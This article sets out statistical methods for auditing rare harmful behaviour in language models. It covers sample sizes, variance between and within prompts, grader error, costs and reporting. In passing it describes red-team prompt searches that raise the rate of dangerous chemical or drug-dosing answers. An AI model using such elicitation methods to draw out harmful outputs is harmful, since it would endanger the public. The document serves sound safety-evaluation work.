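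The rule also assumes that the grader never misses an occurrence. A grader who misses half of them doubles the limit to 6/n.

A good system can fail a clean-run test. If the auditor wants to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 29,956 replies will show the behaviour. One occurrence raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. The audit then can't rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, though it hasn't shown that the rate is that high. To establish the original limit, the auditor would need about 47,400 replies in total, with no second occurrence. It is better to allow for one or two occurrences when planning the test.

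### Comparing two systems

Many findings are comparisons, such as one model giving dangerous advice more often than another. Here the auditor can go wrong by reporting a difference that doesn't exist or by missing one that does. *Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of replies needed from each system is:

```
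n = [ 1.96 × sqrt( 2 × p × (1 − p) )
      + 0.8416 × sqrt( a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b) ) ]² / (a − b)²
```

The two systems' rates are a and b, and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and the 0.8416 sets the power.

Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 435 replies from each system. Distinguishing 20% from 25%, also a five-point gap, takes about 1,094 because results vary more at rates closer to 50%. A doubling is much harder to detect when the rates are low. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,673 replies from each system.

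Small comparisons can wrongly suggest that two systems are equally safe. With 200 replies from each system, a test comparing rates of 5% and 10% would miss the difference slightly more than half the time. A provider could run such a test and present the lack of a significant difference as reassurance. A confidence interval for the difference would show how large a gap the test could have missed. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval here too, partly because it also gives the probability that one system's rate is higher than the other's.

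### Stopping early

These sample sizes assume that the auditor decides the number of replies in advance. In practice, people check results as they arrive and want to stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for chance variation to produce a significant result. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the sample, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% risk of a false alarm. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five checks brings the overall risk back to 5%.

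Sequential tests go further and allow a look after every reply. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the auditor keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another. To decide between a rate of 1% and a rate of 5%, with a risk of error of about 5% either way, the scoring is:

```
reply shows the behaviour:   add ln(0.05 / 0.01) = +1.609
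reply doesn't show it:       add ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.041
stop and choose 5% at +2.944; stop and choose 1% at −2.944
```

Two occurrences in the first eight replies are enough to stop and choose 5%, and 72 clean replies are enough to stop and choose 1%. A fixed-size test would need 181 replies. By a rough calculation, the sequential test needs an average of about 80 if the true rate is 5% and 110 if it is 1%. It saves fewer replies if the true rate is between 1% and 5%, because the score can stay between the stopping thresholds for a long time, and the test may run past 181.

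A sequential test gives a reliable decision but not a reliable estimate of the rate. It stops early when the results run high, so an auditor might stop after two occurrences in eight replies, an observed rate of 25%, even if the true rate is 5%. An auditor who also needs an estimate can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, or collect a fresh sample of fixed size. Auditors can also use sequential tests to watch for changes in a provider's system.

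A clean-run test needs no such correction if the auditor has decided that a single occurrence means failure. Stopping at the first occurrence can't change the verdict, and it saves money on systems that fail. At a true rate of 1%, the auditor can stop after 100 replies on average instead of collecting all 29,956.

### Testing many behaviours at once

Audits usually test more than one behaviour. If an auditor compares two identical systems on 20 independent behaviours, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk by the number of tests, giving each comparison a threshold of 0.25%. At that threshold, distinguishing a behaviour rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 828 replies from each system instead of 435. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences.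 It compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

When an auditor tests for 20 behaviours and finds none in n replies, the Bonferroni correction doubles the upper limit on each behaviour's rate from about 3/n to 6/n. If the same replies can reveal all 20 behaviours, the auditor needs only twice as many replies to keep the original limits.

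These corrections may be too strict for a first screening of hundreds of behaviours. Controlling the *false discovery rate* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among reported results. An auditor who expects one in ten leads to be false can use this method to decide what to investigate, then retest each lead on new replies before accusing a provider.

The new replies matter because the observed rate of a prompt chosen for having the highest rate tends to overstate its true rate. Suppose 50 prompts all have a true rate of 5%, and the auditor sends each one 20 times. There is a 55% chance that at least one prompt shows the behaviour in four or more replies, a rate of at least 20%. If the auditor reports the worst prompt's rate from those same replies, the result mostly reflects luck.

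*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which developers try many prompts and report the best score. It calls the result a winner's curse. Its method repeatedly splits a pool of test questions not used in the search, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure performance. In tests on 11 open-weight models, the winner's score could be inflated enough to change which system looked better. An auditor looking for the worst prompt can apply the same principle by choosing the prompt on one set of replies and measuring its rate on another.

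### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

Directly counting failures that occur once in a million replies would take millions of replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

Jones and colleagues start from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. This probability is tiny for most prompts and much larger for a few. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises as the set grows, and they found that it often rises predictably. They convert each probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, the top of this plot should often be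 close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability P of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1%. With ten times as many prompts, −ln P falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the pattern continues, it falls to 3.07 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2.05 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. An auditor who tested 1,000 prompts would thus predict that someone who tries 100,000 will find one that elicits the behavior about one time in eight.

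The main experiments used machine-written prompts that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and underestimates give false reassurance.

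Those results depend on output probabilities. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which they could calculate from log-probabilities without generating any replies. Measuring the keyword's probability also assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer. Auditors of locked models usually can't see log-probabilities or write the start of an answer.

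The method can work from sampled replies alone, but it needs many of them. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated each prompt's elicitation probability by sampling 100 replies, or 500 where few prompts showed the behaviour, and checking for the keyword anywhere in the reply. With 10,000 prompts, this took at least a million replies. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the small test would stay the highest gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the small test to above 50% in the large one, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time.

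This doesn't mean that sampling works better than log-probabilities, because the forecasts reached at most 10,000 prompts instead of 90,000, and sampling can only measure fairly large probabilities. With 100 replies per prompt, the smallest non-zero estimate is 1%. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour. The behaviour will appear about ten times in 100,000 replies, probably after ten different prompts. The auditor will estimate 1% for each of those prompts, which is 100 times the true value, and then extrapolate from a line fitted to chance results. Sending the ten prompts again would expose the mistake. Under locked settings, the method is therefore of little use unless some prompts in the test already produce the behaviour fairly often.

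Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Even with good estimates, a forecast applies only to future prompts like those tested, so it would not cover attackers who adapt after each refusal.

### Other ways to reach rare behaviours

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much small samples miss. They sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open models at temperature 1.0. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of that increase may be grading error. A grader that wrongly flags an average of one safe reply in 10,000 would record at least one harmful answer for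 63% of the requests even if every reply were safe.

Their remedy is *importance sampling*. They change the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. To correct for the oversampling, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But it requires the model's weights as well as its output probabilities, so an auditor with an ordinary account can't use it. Such an auditor also can't use the method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which samples from the model's internal activity.

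Auditors can apply importance sampling to prompts instead, because they choose the prompts themselves. If 5% of real questions are about mixing medicines and most failures occur on those questions, an auditor can devote half of the test to them and count each failure on them at a tenth of its normal weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs are prone to failure and concentrates on them. The method measured error rates of about 0.1% to 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. In principle this approach works without log-probabilities, since the weights come from the auditor's own sampling plan. However, the auditor needs to know how common each kind of question is in real use, and usually only the provider knows that.

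Another method needs only prompts and replies, but assumes greedy decoding. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe replies, create variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach replies as severe as the worst 1 in 10,000. They estimated the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 queries, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

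A prompt's severity is fixed under greedy decoding but varies from one reply to the next under locked settings, so the method would have to account for prompts that may survive a round by luck. It also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length, so that the early rounds can select for partial progress. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities describe artificial prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

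### What the replies cost

Providers charge by the token, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the leading Claude and GPT models. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning counts as output and can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per reply. Anthropic's *migration guide* describes the same rule for Claude, which applies even when the customer never sees the reasoning. In an example from the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as 3,300 output tokens.

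The table applies that example to two designs, with a 200-token prompt and the December 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The first design distinguishes a rate of 5% from 10%, and the second rules out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The last column assumes batch jobs, which are half price and suit auditors who can wait for their results.

| Model | One reply | 435 replies (one side of a comparison) | 29,956 replies | 29,956 replies, batch |
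|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0017 | $0.73 | $50 | $25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.033 | $15 | $1,001 | $500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.067 | $29 | $2,001 | $1,001 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.134 | $58 | $4,002 | $2,001 |

Comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore cost about $116, or half that in batch. At these prices, cost is not a serious objection to repeated sampling for behaviours that occur in a few percent of replies. A funded research group can also afford to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, though it would have to pay again for each model, version and set of prompts.

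The length of the reasoning is the most uncertain part of the estimate. On Opus 5.5, the 29,956 replies would cost $383 with 300 reasoning tokens each and about $18,200 with 30,000. An auditor who left out reasoning would budget only $204. The amount of reasoning also varies within a test because Claude decides for each request whether to think, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains. A pilot of 50 replies would give a better estimate than any general figure. Lowering the effort setting would reduce the cost, but the auditor would then be testing a different configuration.

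Testing agents costs more. Anthropic prices a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 at $0.58, assuming 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Repeating that session 29,956 times would cost about $17,400, and the batch discount doesn't apply to these sessions.

Grading can cost more than sampling. A person would need about 500 hours to read 29,956 replies at one minute each, which comes to $15,000 at $30 an hour. A small model could grade them all for a few dollars, leaving people to check the replies it flags and a random selection of the rest. Anthropic may also charge for requests to Opus 5.5 that its safety classifiers decline, depending on the type of refusal, and every declined request counts against the customer's rate limit.

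For still rarer behaviours, direct counting soon costs too much. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million replies with no instance of the behaviour, or $200,000 on Opus 5.5 at the standard price. A forecast in the style of Jones and colleagues, with 1,000 prompts and 100 replies to each, would cost about $6,700, but it works only if enough of those prompts produce the behaviour for the auditor to fit a line.

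## Where the variance lies, and what a report must state

An auditor who sends one prompt 385 times can estimate how often the model shows a behaviour on that prompt to within about five percentage points, but learns nothing about other prompts. Most findings are about a kind of request, such as questions about restricted drugs. The auditor therefore has to decide how many different prompts to send and how many times to repeat each one.

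Researchers disagree about the value of repeated runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a US government draft guide to testing, asks NIST to treat them as a fundamental requirement instead of an optional setting. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that repetition could barely narrow the margin of error on a set of coding problems. Both may be right, since the Princeton researchers want to know how consistent a system is, while Zhou and colleagues asked how precisely a test measures the system's average score.

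### Variation within and between prompts

Suppose a model never gives usable dosing advice for a restricted drug on 60% of prompts and gives it half the time on the other 40%, for an overall rate of 20%. An auditor's estimate can differ from that rate because the test includes too many or too few of the prompts that sometimes elicit the advice, or because more or less than half of the sampled replies to those prompts happen to contain it.

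The *between-prompt variance* measures how widely the prompts' rates spread around the average. Here it is 0.6 × (0 − 0.2)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.06. The *within-prompt variance* is the average of p × (1 − p) over all the prompts, which is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.10. If the auditor picks P prompts at random and collects R replies to each, the variance of the average is:

```
variance = between-prompt variance / P + within-prompt variance / (P × R)
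```

The standard error is the square root of this figure. The table shows three ways to spend 1,000 replies.

| Design | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 20 replies each | 0.00120 | 0.00010 | 3.6 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 replies each | 0.00030 | 0.00010 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 reply each | 0.00006 | 0.00010 | 1.3 points |

The within-prompt part of the variance depends on the total number of replies, so it doesn't change if that total stays the same. The between-prompt part depends only on the number of prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error wouldn't fall below about 3.5 points, however many times the auditor repeated them.

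An auditor who treated all 1,000 replies as independent, ignoring which ones shared a prompt, would report 1.3 points for every design. For the 50-prompt test, that is about a third of the correct figure, because those 1,000 replies contain only about as much information about the overall rate as 123 replies to 123 different prompts.

Counting replies without regard to which prompts produced them is especially risky when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model always gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. A test of 50 random prompts has a 61% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, whether the auditor repeats each prompt 20 times or 2,000 times. If 20 replies to each of the 50 prompts are all clean, applying the rule of three to the 1,000 replies gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is below the true rate of 1%. Applying it to the 50 prompts gives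 a limit of 3/50, or 6%, which is safe however the behaviour is spread over the prompts.

### Which prompts the finding covers

Sometimes an auditor makes claims only about the prompts in the test, such as the 50 questions on an election office's official list. Because those questions are the whole population, differences between prompts add no sampling error, and the standard error computed from the same replies falls from 3.6 points to 1.0.

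*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The choice between them can change the result of a comparison. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a set of hard science questions but not in generalized accuracy.

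Auditors usually want to generalize beyond the prompts they test, but they rarely pick those prompts at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a coding website and call it an idealisation to treat them as a sample of all such problems. Generalizing is harder for a red team, because its prompts are designed to provoke bad behaviour and so differ greatly from ordinary ones. Its results might generalize to other prompts the same team would write, but not to what customers ask.

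Keller and colleagues recommend considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the overall rate and the spread between prompts together. In its simplest form, such a model gives prompt i a behaviour rate p_i that satisfies:

```
log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) = m + d_i
```

Here m is the system's overall level, and d_i is how much prompt i differs from it. The method assumes the differences follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from all the replies. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averages, with narrower confidence intervals.

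The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. In the dosing example, the bell curve would fit badly, because 60% of the prompts have a rate of exactly zero and no finite value of d_i can produce that. An auditor with a few hundred prompts is safer using an ordinary average of the prompts' rates. Mixed models are more attractive when data are scarce, as in agent tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian version for such cases, including tests with fewer than 20 data points.

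These statistical models can also help auditors decide whether to repeat questions or add new ones. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions on which the tested AI models averaged about 83%. One set consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models answered individual table questions more consistently than logic questions, but their results varied more across the table questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic set, and adding questions would help more on the table set.

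### Related prompts and paired comparisons

Prompts often come in groups, such as 50 questions each translated into ten languages, or ten versions of a job application that differ only in the name. If a model handles one version badly, it will probably handle the others badly too, so an auditor learns less from 500 translated prompts than from 500 unrelated ones.

The usual remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrows from the social sciences. It adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

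```
clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s)(s_j − s)
```

Here n is the number of results, s_i and s_j are two results from the same group, and s is the average of all results. If results in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

The correction can be large. Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied it to the company's models on two tests. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does these calculations for auditors, using decades-old statistical methods.

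Grouping can also help when two systems answer the same prompts. Some prompts elicit the behaviour from both systems, and subtracting one system's rate from the other's on each prompt removes much of that shared variation. Suppose an auditor sends the same 50 prompts, 20 times each, to two systems with the variances in the dosing example. If the auditor ignores the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 5.1 points. With pairing, it is 3.7 points if the two systems' per-prompt rates have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.1 points if the correlation is 0.9. This method works on locked models because it needs no seed, unlike a comparison on shared random draws.

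Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model at temperature 1 answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4.

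With one reply per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. With repeated replies, temperature 0 is less precise, because repetition can reduce only the within-question variance. In this example, then, an auditor who can no longer set the temperature to 0 loses no precision in measuring the average.

### How much repetition buys

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The website's automatic judge accepted or rejected each program. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems, so repeated runs gave different results on only about a fifth of them.

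They calculated a ceiling for each model, which is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of its score:

```
ceiling = 1 + within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance
```

The median ceiling was 1.34. Even unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. The calculation excludes two models whose settings were inconsistent with the rest.

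In the same study, treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about only these 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

These results may understate how much repetition helps on locked models. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 where they could, and they warn that a higher temperature would increase the within-prompt variance. Gemini 3.6 Flash always runs at 1.0. Some behaviours also vary more than program correctness does. In the dosing example, the ceiling is 2.7, so repetition could reduce the standard error by up to 39%.

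Safety tests may still resemble the coding test more than the dosing example. Only 14.3% of the harmful prompts Larsen tested fell below the chosen threshold for stable responses across temperatures and random seeds.

The split between the two variances also depends on what the auditor measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and, using the providers' default settings, collected 100 replies to each version from every model, 12,000 in all. A scoring program counted the ideas and rated their originality.

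| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Different effects of wording on different models | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated replies to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For an auditor studying one model, the between-prompt variance is the sum of the two wording rows. The average ceiling is then about 1.2 for originality and 3.2 for the number of ideas, even though both measures come from the same replies. Repetition would help little with originality but a lot with the number of ideas. All ten prompts set the same task, and some explicitly asked for originality, so the percentages probably don't apply to prompts on different subjects.

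### Choosing the number of repeats

If new prompts cost nothing, an auditor who only wants a precise average should never repeat one. But someone has to write and check each prompt, and Zhou and colleagues give a formula that takes this into account:

```
best number of repeats = sqrt( (within-prompt variance × cost of a prompt)
                               / (between-prompt variance × cost of a reply) )
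```

Suppose a pharmacist charges $5 to write a dosing prompt and each reply costs 6.7 cents. With the variances in the dosing example, the best number of repeats per prompt is about 11. If a person also grades each reply for 50 cents, the best number falls to about 4.

The exact number of repeats matters little. With a budget of $1,000 and no human grading, any number from 5 to 20 gives a standard error between 2.0 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for a single reply per prompt. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, on their own test, five runs would widen the intervals by only 9% if problems were ten times cheaper than assumed.

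Zhou and colleagues think the best reason to repeat prompts on their test is to learn how much of the variance is between prompts and how much is between replies to the same prompt. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. With one reply per prompt, an auditor can estimate the overall rate and its standard error for new prompts, but can't tell whether the model gives the advice every time on 20% of the prompts or 20% of the time on all of them.

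Suppose the auditor in the dosing example chose 200 prompts with five replies each and got these results:

| Replies with dosing advice, out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 122 | 13 | 25 | 25 | 13 | 2 |

If q is the share of a prompt's replies that contain the advice, the estimates are:

```
within-prompt variance  = average of q × (1 − q) × R / (R − 1)    = 0.10
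between-prompt variance = variance of q − within-prompt variance / R = 0.06
```

The subtraction is necessary because chance variation in the observed shares makes the prompts look more different than they are. For a claim about new prompts, the auditor can skip both formulas and treat each prompt's share as one data point. The standard deviation of the 200 shares is 0.28, and dividing it by the square root of 200 gives the same 2.0 points as before.

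### A ranking that failed its own check

A small test can also produce a ranking that would change with a different set of prompts. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open-weight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and repeated each request two to five times. Sarkar ranked the models by the average overlap between their repeated lists, which ranged from 39% to 96%.

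Sarkar then checked the ranking with a bootstrap, ranking the models again on prompts drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Across 10,000 draws, the worst model stayed last in 99% of the usable rankings and the second-worst kept its place in 86%. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. The test could identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent one, whose score came from only three prompts.

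Combining several rounds of data collection introduced another weakness. Some models had answered the same prompt in more than one round, so Sarkar had to choose which results to keep. The share of prompt-model pairs with identical lists on every run was 27.6% under one reasonable rule and 20.5% under another. The choice of rule changed the scores of four of the eight models.

Sarkar also withdrew a claim that models from two Chinese developers were inaccessible. The test software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, so slow reasoning models may have looked unavailable. Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the provider had since retired the models. Auditors of reasoning models face the same risk, and the missing replies won't be a random sample if the model takes longest on the hardest prompts.

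### The grader as a source of variance

When a model grades the replies, its verdicts vary too. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software sets no temperature for its grader, so the provider applies its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts changed on replies near the pass-fail line, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single reply.

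Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the grader choose the most likely token, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and one or two of the seven borderline replies still changed verdict at this setting. Tamba points out that the setting isn't available on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. However, auditors can choose their grader more freely than the system they audit, so they could use an open-weight model instead.

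Seven borderline replies don't show how often a grader's verdicts change across a whole audit. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that verdicts changed at temperature 0 when models judged which of two replies was safer. The paper suggests that such changes may only mean that the grader rates the two replies as about equally safe, and recommends repeating the grading and averaging the results.

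Random changes of this kind tend to cancel out over many replies. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a small test in which a grader scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread in one reply's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The average scores still ranked the replies equally well at every temperature, correlating at about 0.88 with the correct order.

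A consistently strict or lenient grader is a bigger problem, because its errors don't cancel out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three models grade 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Differences in how the graders treated particular replies and responded to the wording of their instructions accounted for another 29%. Variation between repeated grades of the same reply by the same grader accounted for less than 0.5%.

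Using three graders and three versions of their instructions cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader with one version. Using five versions and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as one grader with one version, and would reduce the error by only another 5%. MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

In the dosing example, suppose three graders read the same 1,000 replies and find the advice in 17%, 20% and 23% of them. Their standard deviation is 3 points. If the auditor had picked one of them at random, the standard error would be 3.6 points instead of 2.0:

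```
one grader:     sqrt( 2.0² + 3.0² )     = 3.6 points
three graders:  sqrt( 2.0² + 3.0² / 3 ) = 2.6 points
```

With 1,000 different prompts and one grader, the standard error would be 3.3 points. The auditor would gain more by adding two graders to the 200-prompt test than by writing 800 more prompts.

Several graders can agree and still be wrong, so an auditor also needs people to check some of the verdicts. If a grader catches 90% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of dangerous replies would be 22% when the true rate is 20%. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be almost 6%, and most of the flagged replies would be harmless.

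### Agents and multi-step runs

The steps in one agent run are not independent, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If an auditor gives an agent 40 tasks, runs each five times and records 30 steps per run, the result is 6,000 steps but only 200 runs and 40 tasks. The number of tasks matters most for a claim about new tasks.

An agent with a 70% average might always complete the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest, or it might complete every task 70% of the time. In the first case, all the variance is between tasks, so an auditor who knows this wastes money by repeating a task. In the second, all the variance is within tasks, and a repeat is as informative as a new task. The Princeton researchers point out that a developer can look for the cause of failures that always occur on the same tasks, while unpredictable failures are much harder to fix.

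Their comment draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but the overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. These models are at least a year old, so the results may not hold for the agents of December 2026.

An agent's performance also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the results of each step back to it. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks in a command-line interface. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. When Messing included variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all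 16 pairs.

Providers also publish intervals of this narrower kind. Messing notes that OpenAI computes the intervals in its system cards by resampling the attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI acknowledges this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". For claims about new tasks, readers can treat such an interval as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Repeated runs are easier to justify for agents than for short questions because good agent tasks are expensive to build. If a task costs $500 and a run costs 58 cents, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives about 16 repeats per task, using the variances they measured on coding problems. Most auditors will do far fewer because long runs take time, but running each task only once would be a poor use of expensive tasks.

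### What to report

No official guide yet fully covers this kind of audit. NIST released its draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance for automated tests of language models and agents. According to the Princeton comment, the draft concentrates on what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to how they behave.

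The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, built on the draft in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) gives advice to outside evaluators but does not cover agents, tests of safeguards or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

Most of the advice still applies when providers fix the sampling settings. According to the Princeton comment, the NIST draft advises evaluators to define the objective, document the settings, account for variation between prompts and between replies, consider publishing results for individual prompts, and limit their claims to what the test supports. The draft treats publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers would also have evaluators report the variation across repeated runs of each task, the worst outcomes, and the effect of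 small changes to the prompt.

The international network recommends using the same graders and criteria for every system in a comparison, and checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Sarkar's experience suggests that a report must also state any missing replies and the rule for combining data.

The table applies this advice to the dosing example, with 200 prompts and five replies to each. The details are invented.

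| What to state | Entry for the dosing example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gave usable dosing advice for a restricted drug in 20% of replies |
| Prompts covered | Requests like the 200 in the test, which pharmacists based on 200 separate scenarios |
| Number of replies | Five per prompt, 1,000 in total, decided before the test |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, fixed by the provider; medium reasoning effort, set by the auditor; no system instruction |
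| Route and dates | The provider's own API, November 16–18, 2026 |
| Missing or combined data | 14 requests timed out and succeeded on a second attempt; one round of collection |
| Graders | Three named models with published instructions, which found rates of 17%, 20% and 23% |
| Human check | Two pharmacists graded 150 random replies; the report gives the graders' rates of missed cases and false alarms |
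| Variance | 0.06 between prompts, 0.10 within prompts |
| Standard error | 2.0 points for new prompts, or 2.6 including differences between graders; 1.0 for these 200 prompts with one grader |
| 95% interval | 15% to 25% for new prompts, including differences between graders |
| Consistency | By the middle grader's verdicts, 122 prompts never produced the advice, 76 did so in some replies and two in all five |
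| Worst replies | Four recommended a potentially fatal dose |
| Sensitivity to wording | Not tested |
| Data | Public counts for every prompt; transcripts on request, because they contain dangerous advice |
| Limits | English only, with no follow-up questions and no other effort settings |

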